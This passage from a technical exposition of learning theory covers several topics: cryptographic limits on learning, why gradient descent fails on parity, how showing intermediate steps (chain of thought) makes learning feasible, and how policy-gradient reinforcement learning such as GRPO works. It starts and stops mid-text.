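5. Now suppose an efficient learner could predict the outputs of these functions with 51 per cent accuracy. To test an unknown function, someone could train the learner on some pairs and measure its accuracy on 100,000 new inputs. For coin flips the accuracy would be about 50 per cent and would almost never reach 50.7. For a pseudorandom function it would be about 51. The learner would distinguish the two, which step 4 rules out.

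If one-way functions exist, no efficient method learns every efficiently computable function. Magen and colleagues state a strong form of this result, in which a learner can't do noticeably better than guessing even when all inputs are equally likely, the labels are correct, and the learner may return any program.

The obstacle is computation, not a shortage of examples. With 2¹²⁸ possible keys, the formula for finite classes shows that about 9,300 input-output pairs are enough for 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. But for a well-designed cipher, the best known ways of finding a key are barely faster than trying every one, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second.

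In work published in full in 1994, Kearns and Valiant showed that an efficient method for learning Boolean formulas, or threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, would break RSA, a widely used public-key encryption system. Such threshold circuits are a simple kind of neural network. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt their own messages, and so can make as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like. The person with the private key can decrypt quickly, so an efficient program for the task exists. If a learner could find that program from the pairs, anyone could read everyone else's messages. This is a very direct counterexample to the strong claim, because the examples are easy to make and contain no errors.

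### What would follow if P = NP

The argument depends on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. If they don't exist, learning might be much easier. In the extreme case, P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a filled-in sudoku.

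Deciding whether some circuit with at most s gates fits a given set of input-output pairs is in NP, because a program can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it on the pairs. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can decide this, and a learner could use it to find a smallest circuit that fits. The learner would try s = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer was yes. It would then work out the circuit's description one bit at a time, asking at each step whether any fitting circuit of that size has a description that starts with the bits found so far followed by 0.

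By the Occam bound, that circuit would probably also be right on new inputs. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 gates computes the target function, which has 100 input bits. The learner's circuit can't be larger, and there are at most about 2²²⁰⁰⁰ circuits of that size, so about 1.5 million pairs are enough for 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. So if P = NP, every efficiently computable function can be learned in polynomial time, whatever the distribution of inputs.

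If the strong claim covers every efficiently computable function, it is thus true if P = NP and false if one-way functions exist. These conditions can't both hold, because inverting a one-way function is a search problem that P = NP would make easy. But both may fail. NP problems could be hard only in rare cases, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on cases people can generate at random. Neither argument shows whether the claim would then be true. Most researchers believe that one-way functions exist, and everyday encryption relies on their existence.

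A related result concerns fitting the pairs rather than predicting new ones. Abbe and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that finding the best-fitting weights is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units, and even if such a network produced the labels. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. This result leaves open whether a learner could succeed by fitting a larger network instead. The cryptographic argument rules that out because it covers every program a learner might return.

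It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary tasks such as recognizing faces, because cryptographic functions, unlike faces, are designed to look random. The argument shows that some tasks with short programs can't be learned in feasible time, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a particular task is one of them. Parity is a useful example because it isn't a cipher, and an efficient method for learning it has long existed.

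### Solving parity by elimination

Each example of a parity function is an equation. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit is among the chosen ones and 0 if not, and define s₂, s₃ and s₄ in the same way. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the output is the sum of the s values at the positions where the input has a one. The four pairs in the earlier table of parity examples give four equations:

- 1011 has output 1, so s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1.
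- 0110 has output 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- 1110 has output 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.
- 1010 has output 0, so s₁ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the equations for 1011 and 1010 cancels s₁ and s₃ and leaves s₄ = 1. Adding those for 1110 and 1010 leaves s₂ = 0. The equation for 0110 then gives s₃ = 1, and the one for 1010 gives s₁ = 1. This correctly identifies the chosen bits as the first, third and fourth.

This method, Gaussian elimination, usually needs a few more than n random examples for n bits, and on the order of n³ steps. For 50 bits that is about 125,000 steps, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

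The method works only if the labels are correct. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and the method adds 25 equations to isolate one unknown. The sum is wrong if an odd number of those labels are wrong, which happens about 49.8 per cent of the time, so the answer is little better than a coin flip. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that researchers believe noisy parity is hard for every method, even when few bits are chosen and few labels are wrong, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this difficulty.

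### Why gradient descent fails on parity

Gradient descent can fail even when every label is correct. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of n bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10n units, more than enough to compute any parity of n bits. As n grew, the accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell. At about 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training.

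A nearly correct solution scores no better than guessing. A network that has found only 49 of the 50 chosen bits computes a different parity function, so it scores 50 per cent. Training by small improvements therefore has almost no slope to follow towards the answer.

A short calculation gives the size of that slope. Suppose outputs are written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Let h(x) be the target parity, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which p(x) changes as one particular weight changes.

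1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope for that weight is the average of p(x)g(x) over all inputs, minus the average of h(x)g(x). Only the second average depends on the target.
2. Because any two parities agree on half of the inputs, the average of their product is zero. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like 2ⁿ axes at right angles to each other.
3. By the same reasoning as Pythagoras's theorem, if one squares the average of h(x)g(x) for every parity h and adds up the results, the total is the average of g(x)².
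4. The total is shared among 2ⁿ parities. For a randomly chosen target, the expected square is the average of g(x)² divided by 2ⁿ.

Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. As the target varies, the variance of the gradient (the list of slopes for all the weights) is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At n = 50, the bound is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ times G². The table also gives the square root, which is the typical size of the part of the gradient that depends on the target.

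| Bits | Variance, as a share of G² | Typical size, as a share of G | Pairs to average before it shows | Examples for elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.03 | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00003 | about 10⁹ | about 30 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 10¹⁵ | about 50 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10³⁰ | about 100 |

The fourth column is a rough estimate. The random error in a slope averaged over a batch shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so reducing it to the size of the useful part takes about 2ⁿ pairs.

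None of these steps depends on the design of the network, so a deeper or wider one has the same problem at any given setting of its weights. The result also doesn't require the inputs to be bits. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proved something similar for functions that pass a weighted sum of real numbers through a repeating wave, even if the inputs follow a smooth bell-shaped distribution. The loss can be flat almost everywhere except close to the solution, and it may have no misleading low points.

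### Statistical queries

Kearns explained this kind of failure in the 1990s, before anyone applied his explanation to deep networks. In his model, a learner can request averages over all input-output pairs, correct to within a set tolerance, but cannot see individual examples. For instance, it could request the fraction of pairs in which the third input bit equals the output. For a parity of two or more bits, that fraction is always one half, whether or not the third bit is among those chosen.

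Gradient descent on the average loss fits this model, because each slope is an average over pairs. Kearns proved that learning an unknown parity takes exponentially many such queries. By the calculation above, a query with a tolerance of 0.001, for example, can rule out at most about a million parities, because for all the others the answer is indistinguishable from no correlation. There are about 10¹⁵ parities on 50 bits, so in the worst case a learner needs about a billion queries. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it combines individual examples, which can't be seen in an average.

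### Fixed and sparse parities

Kearns's theorem concerns a parity that the learner doesn't know. If the chosen bits are known, a learner can return the function without looking at any data, so the theorem can't explain why gradient descent also fails on one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir study this case for ordinary networks with one hidden layer, whose weights start at random values from a bell curve, with a little random noise added at each training step. They prove that the number of steps needed for any real progress grows exponentially with the number of chosen bits. For almost all settings of the weights, the useful slope is so small that training becomes a random walk.

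The constants in this theorem are loose. With 1,000 units, noise of size 0.01 and a million steps, it applies only to parities of about 1,500 bits or more, while in experiments training already fails at about 30. The theorem also depends on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network can learn the parity of all the bits efficiently if each starting weight is +1 or −1 at random, and that adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents this.

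A calculation by Shoshani and Shamir gives a likely reason. If all the weights into a unit have the same size, the unit takes a kind of majority vote of its inputs. For 101 bits, the correlation between such a vote and the full parity is a few hundredths, while with weights drawn from a bell curve it is typically below 0.00001. But a network that starts with equal weights on all bits is already suited to the full parity, and this does not help it find the right bits when the parity uses only an unknown half of them.

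Training can find sparse parities, in which only a small number k of the n bits matter, in feasible time. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of up to 30. For every kind, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, and nothing in the networks' design favoured functions of few bits. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the best that statistical-query algorithms can do. This is polynomial for a fixed k, but it rises quickly as k grows. With 1,000 bits, n³ is 10⁹ and n¹⁰ is 10³⁰.

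During these runs the error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that the slopes for the relevant bits differ slightly from the others from the start, and that training steadily amplifies this difference while the error rate hardly changes. The timing of the drop is also evidence against a blind search that ends in a lucky guess. Such a search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The length of the wait also depended mostly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples came up. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that training has failed.

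### Networks built to run other learning algorithms

The limit on statistical queries applies to averages over all pairs, but a training batch can be as small as one pair. Abbe and Sandon prove that, in principle, gradient descent with one pair per step on a suitable network of polynomial size can match the accuracy of any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination on parity. If each step instead uses the average over all pairs, accuracy on parities of many bits stays very close to a half on any network of polynomial size, even when the noise in each step is tiny.

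The proof builds the learning algorithm into the starting network. Some weights act as the algorithm's memory, and the network is designed so that the ordinary update after each example changes them as the algorithm would. The starting network doesn't depend on the function it has to learn. It can run a general-purpose method that covers every learning problem solvable within a set polynomial limit on time and examples.

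Abbe, Kamath and colleagues extended this to larger batches and found that the limit depends on numerical precision. If the computer calculates slopes with an error below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, gradient descent can still imitate any learner that works from examples. For a batch of 1,000 pairs, 13 binary digits of precision are enough. If the batch is much larger than the precision can support, gradient descent is no more powerful than learning from statistical queries.

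These proofs show that the claim "gradient descent can't learn parity" needs conditions on the network and its starting weights. They do little to support the strong claim, because someone has to write a learning algorithm into the weights first and could more easily run it directly, as Abbe and Sandon more or less acknowledge. Networks that start from ordinary random weights still fail to learn parity. The cryptographic limit also still applies, because a network that imitates efficient learners can't learn anything that no efficient learner can.

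### Targets with parts that training can learn in stages

All these hardness results are about the worst case. They show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, or that a typical parity is. They are compatible with most useful tasks being easy, but something must still make those tasks easy. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that any explanation of why training succeeds must fail for parity, so an explanation that covers every target can't be right.

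Shamir's results show that an explanation of when training is feasible has to involve the target function and the inputs together. For each function in a class of small networks, he showed that some distribution of inputs defeats a broad family of efficient methods, assuming that a related problem is hard. A simple target is therefore not enough. The repeating-wave functions are hard to learn even when the inputs are well behaved.

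One promising explanation for why training succeeds on useful tasks is that partial solutions already lower the loss. Emmanuel Abbe and several co-authors studied this with "staircase" functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each bit is written as +1 or −1. The last term, x₁x₂x₃, is a parity, which alone is uncorrelated with any single bit. But the full staircase function correlates with x₁, so training can learn that bit first. Once the network responds to x₁, also using x₂ lowers the loss further, and then x₃ becomes useful in the same way.

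With 50 bits, a learner that adds one bit at a time compares at most 50 candidates at the first stage, 49 at the second and so on, or 1,275 in all. If the function is the parity of an unknown subset of the 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and the learner can't find the bits one by one in any order.

In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz turned this into a measure called leap complexity. Roughly, the leap is the largest number of new bits that a learner has to discover together before its predictions improve. It is 1 for a staircase and k for a parity of k bits. They argued that training time grows as a power of n that increases with the leap, and proved a version of this for a restricted class of functions. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz similarly proposed that learning a function built as a tree of gates depends on whether the tree's intermediate results correlate with the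 final output.

Photographs and text plausibly have this structure. A network that responds only to blue water picks out ships better than chance, and one that has learned only word frequencies predicts text better than a uniform guess. But the theorems concern artificial functions with simple input distributions. Nobody has measured the leap of face recognition, and it isn't clear what the "bits" would be.

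### Hard targets without bad local minima

Researchers have proved that several simplified models have no bad local minima, which people often blame when training fails. A bad local minimum is a setting of the weights where every small change raises the loss but a better setting exists elsewhere. We can learn little about hard targets from these proofs, because the models either can't represent hard targets or take too long to run. For example, a deep network without a nonlinear step can only compute linear functions, so it can't compute parity.

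Furman and colleagues studied a model that avoids both problems. A tree tensor network is a tree of small tables of adjustable numbers. Each table combines the outputs of the branches below it, using a function that is linear in each output separately, and passes the result up. With the right numbers, a table can act as an AND, OR or XOR gate, where XOR gives the parity of two bits. The tree can therefore compute any logical formula that uses each input once, and it runs quickly. Since the tree can represent every parity, by Kearns's theorem gradient descent on the average loss can't efficiently learn all the functions it can compute.

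They nevertheless prove that, when the tree can represent the target, the loss has no bad local minima among weights of minimum norm, meaning settings that represent their function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Even without the minimum-norm condition, there is a path from any setting that doesn't compute the target along which the loss never rises and eventually falls. They checked their two main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

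The remaining obstacles are saddle points, where every slope is zero but some direction eventually leads down. Furman and colleagues prove that every stationary point other than a solution occurs where part of the tree's capacity is unused. For the parity of all n bits, one such point has every number in every table equal to one half, so the tree gives both answers equal weight whatever the input. Moving a small distance r from this point can lower the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. With 64 bits and a distance of 0.1, that power of r is 10⁻³³, so gradient descent would barely move even though a way down exists.

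This fits the parity calculation, where the useful slope was also exponentially small. But it is one worked case, and Furman and colleagues only conjecture that flat saddles make other targets hard. They don't prove that training usually reaches this saddle, and they show that dropping the theorem's assumptions, for instance by allowing loops instead of a tree, can bring back bad local minima. Ordinary networks can also have bad local minima.

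## Showing the intermediate steps as well as the answers

Gradient descent fails on parity because a partly correct solution scores no better than a guess, so training can't improve the solution gradually. Step supervision makes gradual improvement possible by adding correct intermediate results to each example, between the input and the answer.

Suppose an input has 50 bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the target is the parity of 25 of them, which is their product. If these 25 bits are x₁ to x₂₅, a teacher can write out the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on up to the 25th, which is the answer. Each product after the first is the previous one multiplied by a single input bit.

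A learner can work out each step separately. At the last step it can try every pair of earlier values, since 50 input bits and 24 running products make only 2,701 pairs. A pair with the wrong product differs from the correct value on half of all inputs, so after 30 random examples the chance that any such pair still fits at any step is below 1 in 10,000. Without the steps, the learner has to choose among about 10¹⁴ sets of 25 bits. Gradient descent should also be able to learn the steps, because each is a parity of only two values, and Barak and colleagues found that networks can learn parities of two to four bits in feasible time.

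Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that training on intermediate steps lets a simple recurrent network learn the parity of a chosen set of bits. Such a network processes one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The steps form a tree that starts with the parities of neighbouring pairs of chosen bits and combines these in pairs until it reaches the answer. Gradient descent on one example at a time then learns the task in a number of updates polynomial in the number of bits.

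The proof has to account for the fact that the network always receives the correct earlier steps in training, but in use has to build on its own, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 128 chosen bits the tree has 127 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step gives at most 1.27 per cent wrong answers. Long chains need much more reliable steps, because at the same error rate, with independent errors, a chain of 10,000 steps would be free of mistakes only about 37 per cent of the time.

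A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, easily learned parity on 32-bit inputs when trained with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

The method works for far more than parity. For any function that a program computes in polynomial time, a teacher can write out a trace that lists, in order, the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the function. Each value depends on only a few earlier ones. Wies and colleagues proved that a recurrent network can learn every such function from these traces in polynomial time. That includes pseudorandom functions, which no efficient method can learn from inputs and outputs alone if one-way functions exist. This cryptographic limit does not apply to learning from traces, because they contain intermediate values that a cipher is designed to hide.

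### Simple predictors and long chains

A language model writes autoregressively, meaning it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next token from the longer text. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that very simple predictors are enough if they can write intermediate tokens. The predictors in the paper are linear, so each one compares a weighted sum of the earlier tokens with a fixed number.

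No single linear predictor can compute the parity of two bits x and y, but two can do it in sequence. The first outputs a = 1 if x + y is at least 2, and a = 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 if x + y − 2a is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. For x = y = 1, x + y − 2a is 0, so the answer is 0. For x = 1 and y = 0, it is 1, so the answer is 1. In the same way, a chain of linear predictors can compute any efficiently computable function by producing one token for each gate of a circuit that computes it. Linear predictors are easy to train, so learning is feasible when the training examples show every intermediate step.

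Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task needs its length complexity, and shows that shorter chains can take more computing time. Combining 64 chosen bits two at a time takes 63 steps, while combining them four at a time takes only 21. But if the 64 bits are chosen from 100 input bits, there are 4,950 possible pairs for the learner's first step and about 3.9 million possible sets of four.

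His construction uses a different predictor at each position in the chain, whereas a real language model uses the same weights for every token. Learning a separate rule at each position also makes the number of examples needed grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

### Learning one rule that applies at every step

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, require the same rule throughout. Their basic object is a next-token generator f, a function from any string to one token. Starting with the input, the procedure applies f, adds the new token to the string, and repeats this T times. The last of the T tokens is the answer. They then define two ways to learn f's answers:

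- In *end-to-end learning*, each example contains an input and the last token.
- In *chain-of-thought learning*, each example contains an input and all T tokens.

In both cases, the learner is scored only on its final token for new inputs. The table shows how many examples are enough, omitting constants and the factors for accuracy and confidence. The Littlestone dimension, in the third row, is the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make when it predicts answers one at a time and sees the correct answer after each prediction.

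| Measure of the class of generators | Answers only | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of generators, N | log N | log N |
| VC dimension, V | T × V | V × log T |
| Littlestone dimension, L | L × log T | at most L × log T |
| Computing time, if single steps are easy to fit | can be infeasible | polynomial |

With a VC dimension of 100 and chains of 1,000 tokens, T × V is 100,000, while V × log₂ T is about 1,000. The difference comes from how many possibilities the learner has to consider. With the steps shown, m examples contain mT strings, each with a known next token. The number of ways a class of VC dimension V can label these strings grows roughly as (mT)ⱽ, and the logarithm of that number grows with log T. If the steps are hidden and each token is 0 or 1, up to 2ᵀ different chains could lie between an input and its answer, and the logarithm of 2ᵀ is proportional to T.

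Later work has improved some of these figures. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) reports a proof by Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran that when the steps are shown and the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples need not grow with T. The paper also proves that on the order of L examples are enough when the steps are shown, and that some classes need L × log T when only the answers are shown.

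The first row is the most relevant to programs of limited length, and in that row, showing the steps doesn't change the bound on the number of examples. As with parity, the answers alone can be enough to specify the function. Showing the steps mainly saves computing time, because a learner can treat every token as a separate example and only has to fit single steps. Joshi and colleagues prove that if RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn even linear generators from answers alone.

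They also show that a learner can use chains of intermediate steps to learn any program that runs in reasonable time. They model a program as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table. For each combination of current state and symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If each token records one step of the machine, the learner can fill in the table by copying what it observes. It can fill in the entries it never sees arbitrarily, because the machine will rarely use them on new inputs.

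A machine with 100 states and three symbols has 300 entries in its transition table. The formula for finite classes gives about 192,000 traces for 1 per cent error with 99 per cent confidence. This number is the same whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion, although longer traces take longer to process.

Magen and colleagues found that the generator can be a single neuron, used again for every token. For a circuit with n inputs and s gates, it needs on the order of ns + s² weights and writes on the order of s² tokens, after a fixed rearrangement of the input. The neuron always applies the same weight to the value written three tokens ago, so two connections with the same delay would have to share a weight. They avoid this by spacing out the gates so that no two pairs have the same delay. For example, the neuron can write the values of four gates at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7,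 because the six delays between those steps are all different (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6). It writes zeros at the other steps.

Suppose this neuron writes 1 when its weighted sum is at least zero. If the learner sees complete chains, each token gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. If the learner sees just inputs and final answers, no algorithm can efficiently learn the same neurons, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

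Magen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and it classified 72.15 per cent of the test images correctly. They then trained a single neuron on the network's internal values for 4,000 images. The neuron classified 72.11 per cent of the test images correctly and agreed with the network on 99.5 per cent of them. But those internal values came from a network that could already classify photographs, so the neuron did not have to discover how to do so, and it reproduced nearly all of the network's mistakes.

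### What intermediate tokens let a transformer compute

Intermediate tokens also increase what a transformer can compute, however its weights were obtained. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. If it has to answer immediately, it performs the same number of consecutive steps however long the input is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, such a transformer can compute only what threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. These circuits can compute parity, so this limit does not explain why parity is hard to learn. The limit probably does rule out tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps, where each swap acts on the result of the one before. Most researchers believe that these circuits can't do this for inputs of every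 length, but nobody has proved it.

Every token the transformer writes becomes part of its next input, so the computation can continue through all the layers again. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 intermediate tokens can compute in about 50,000 consecutive stages. For the cups, the model can write down the new order after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that transformers with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can compute exactly the yes-or-no functions that programs can compute in polynomial time. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer can simulate a circuit with T gates using T intermediate tokens. Like the universal approximation theorem, these proofs establish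 that suitable weights exist. Training on the intermediate steps is one way to find them.

### Learning to multiply

Multiplication shows why the steps matter. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the last digit depends only on the last digits of those numbers, but the thousands digit depends on all eight digits, through ten single-digit products and the carries between columns. A network trained on answers alone gets no separate information about these products or carries. If the examples include the intermediate steps, each token depends on a few digits that are already written.

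Malach trained a four-layer network with 775 million weights on intermediate steps of this kind. The network had no attention, the mechanism that transformers use to look up earlier tokens. The training sequences wrote out the multiplication algorithm in more detail than earlier work had done, and a special token for each pair of digits let the network learn single-digit products as a lookup table. Training used three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers. The table gives the results, with the GPT-4 and Goat figures taken from an earlier study.

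| Model | Whole product correct | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Malach's network, 775 million weights | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Goat, a transformer trained on arithmetic, 7 billion weights | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 5.3% | 61.8% |

Malach's network learned to multiply four-digit numbers, but the comparison does not show how much the intermediate steps contributed. The two GPT models were general-purpose language models from 2023 that were not trained specifically for this task, and he reports no result for his own network trained on answers alone. All the test numbers also had four digits, so the result does not show whether the network can multiply longer ones. Training on the steps did not guarantee success either, since a transformer with 70 million weights trained on the same kind of intermediate steps got only 72 per cent of digits right.

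Wies and colleagues cite a fairer comparison by Nye and others, in which the same model was trained to add eight-digit numbers. It reached over 99 per cent accuracy when it trained with the intermediate calculations and about 35 per cent without them.

### Correct steps from people who work differently

The theorems above assume that all the steps come from one rule. In practice, people reach the same answer in different ways. One person works out 27 × 14 as 270 + 108, and another as 420 − 42, so a model trained on both methods has to predict different next tokens for the same problem.

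*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether differences between sources' steps can remove the benefit of showing steps. It assumes that several sources always give correct steps and the same final answers, and that traces from any single source would be easy to learn from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning can still be infeasible in two situations.

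Training traces can come from several sources that each cover a different kind of problem. A learner can train a separate predictor on each source's traces, but each predictor is reliable only on its source's kind of problem. Given a new problem, the learner may be unable to tell which predictor to trust, even if there are only two sources and every training trace names its source. In that case, the learner can efficiently produce a short list that very probably contains a correct chain of steps, but it cannot efficiently pick the right answer from the list.

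In the other situation, all sources cover the same problems, but the learner doesn't know which source wrote each trace. When the number of sources grows slowly, no efficient method can learn from the mixture, even with any polynomial number of traces. A fairly small set of traces known to come from one source would be enough.

These are worst-case results, and a large network could probably still learn from examples that mix two ways of multiplying. But the results are consistent with the effort developers put into preparing training data that shows intermediate steps. NuminaMath-CoT is a collection of worked mathematical solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums, rewritten in a uniform format. Llama 3's developers used a model to grade code samples for style as well as correctness.

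Letting the learner choose its questions also helps. Joshi, Magen and their co-authors give a method that requests steps in rounds, with one source answering each round, and combines the predictors from all the rounds. As the target error shrinks, the method needs more rounds and more ordinary input-output pairs, but it does not need more traces from each source.

### Where the steps come from

These results seem to restore much of the strong claim, since any efficiently computable task becomes learnable if the examples show suitable steps. But someone has to supply those steps, and the people who can often have an algorithm already. A teacher who writes out the running products for a parity function knows the chosen bits and could write the one-line program instead. Whoever can record the steps of an RSA decryption has the private key. A program that prints the working for a multiplication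 can also multiply. In such cases, training copies an existing algorithm into a network. Malach acknowledges that data with such long sequences may be expensive or even impossible to get.

Nobody can write down the steps for recognizing a face, but networks do it well without them. Training on intermediate steps helps most where people can carry out the steps in particular cases but can't state a rule for choosing them. For example, a mathematician can explain every line of a proof she has written, but she usually can't give a procedure that would have found it. A network trained on many proofs may learn to choose useful steps in new ones, which nobody knew how to program. The theorems offer less assurance here because they assume that a single simple rule produced all the demonstrations.

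One reply to the shortage of traces is that people have already written many of them. Magen and colleagues point out that the text used to train language models often contains worked solutions, mathematical derivations and other step-by-step explanations. Developers later add more, written by people or by stronger models. Language models therefore receive some step supervision for thousands of tasks, even though nobody set out to collect it for them. This is a good reply for school mathematics and much of programming, because textbooks and forums contain the working as well as the answers.

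It is weaker for tasks with long computations, because writers leave out steps that their readers can fill in. In the parity example, if the text gave only every fourth running product, each new product would depend on five earlier values instead of two. Near the end of the chain, the learner would have to search about 3.5 million sets of five instead of about 2,700 pairs. With larger gaps, the search soon becomes as hopeless as learning from the answer alone. Wies and colleagues leave open how much a learner could gain from only a few intermediate results.

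Published work also tends to leave out failed attempts. A finished proof shows that each line follows from earlier ones, but it often doesn't show why the author tried that line or what she tried first. A model trained only on finished proofs has few examples of someone noticing a mistake and going back.

Stronger models can write out more of the missing steps for weaker ones, but this doesn't help with a task that no existing model or person can do. If a model occasionally produces a correct chain of steps, reinforcement learning can make such chains more common without a teacher's steps, as long as there is a way to check the answer.

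## Rewarding outputs when no correct answer is supplied

A reward contains less information than an input-output pair. If a photograph belongs to one of ten classes, the pair includes the correct class. With a reward, the learner finds out only whether its guess was right, so a wrong guess leaves nine classes. The difference grows with the length of the output. If the product of two ten-digit numbers has twenty digits, a pair supplies all of them, while a reward of zero rules out just one of about 10²⁰ possible answers.

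Training with a reward doesn't require anyone to know the correct output. For example, a proof checker can score a proof of a theorem that no one has proved before. The checker also accepts every valid proof, whereas an input-output pair shows only one, and training on that pair penalizes all the others.

For a yes-or-no answer, a reward gives the learner the same information as an input-output pair, because if 0 was wrong, 1 was right. Rewarding the final answer therefore can't make an unknown parity easier to identify from inputs and answers alone. It can still help a model that writes intermediate tokens by making some ways of reaching the answer more common than others.

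### Policy-gradient training

Developers usually train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses its outputs. One update has four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same input, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A verifier gives each output a reward, such as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
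3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result, called the advantage, is positive for outputs that did better than average.
4. Backpropagation finds how the logarithm of each output's probability changes with every weight. The program multiplies these slopes by the output's advantage, adds up the results for the group, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

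Outputs that scored above average become more probable, and the rest less probable. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change.

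A model with one weight, θ, shows why this raises the average reward. Suppose it gives the correct answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and p is 0.2. The slope of log p is 1 − p, or 0.8. If no average is subtracted, a correct attempt contributes its reward of 1 times 0.8, and a wrong one contributes nothing because its reward is zero. One attempt in five is correct, so the average contribution is 0.16, which equals p(1 − p), the slope of the average reward p.

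The program finds this direction from its own attempts and their scores. It doesn't need the verifier's gradient, so the verifier can be a unit test that returns only pass or fail.

The method is wasteful when outputs are long, because every token in an output has the same advantage. If a solution of 1,000 tokens goes wrong in one line, the update also makes the correct lines less probable. Only the average over many attempts separates the good lines from the bad one. A process reward avoids this by scoring each step separately, but it needs someone or something that can check the steps.

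### The cost of a first success

A learner that succeeds with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. If p is 1 in 1,000, the average is 1,000 attempts, and the first 1,000 all fail 37 per cent of the time. Blindly guessing a twenty-digit product takes 10²⁰ attempts on average, or about 3,200 years at a billion attempts a second. Until the first success, every output earns the same reward, so training has no information about which outputs are better.

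Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If the verifier reports how many of the twenty digits are right, the learner can change one digit at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and find the product in at most 181 attempts. But many verifiers can't grade wrong answers. A password check, for example, rejects every wrong password in the same way, however close it is to the right one.

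The usual way around the problem is to start with a model that already succeeds sometimes. A language model's training text includes worked calculations, so its attempts at multiplication are much better than random guesses.

### Parity with steps in a quarter of the examples

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, worked out what such a start can do for parity. Their task was to compute the parity of all 50 input bits, each written as +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples had long outputs that listed the running products x₁, x₁x₂ and so on up to the answer. The rest had short outputs that gave only the answer. Every output ended with a marker.

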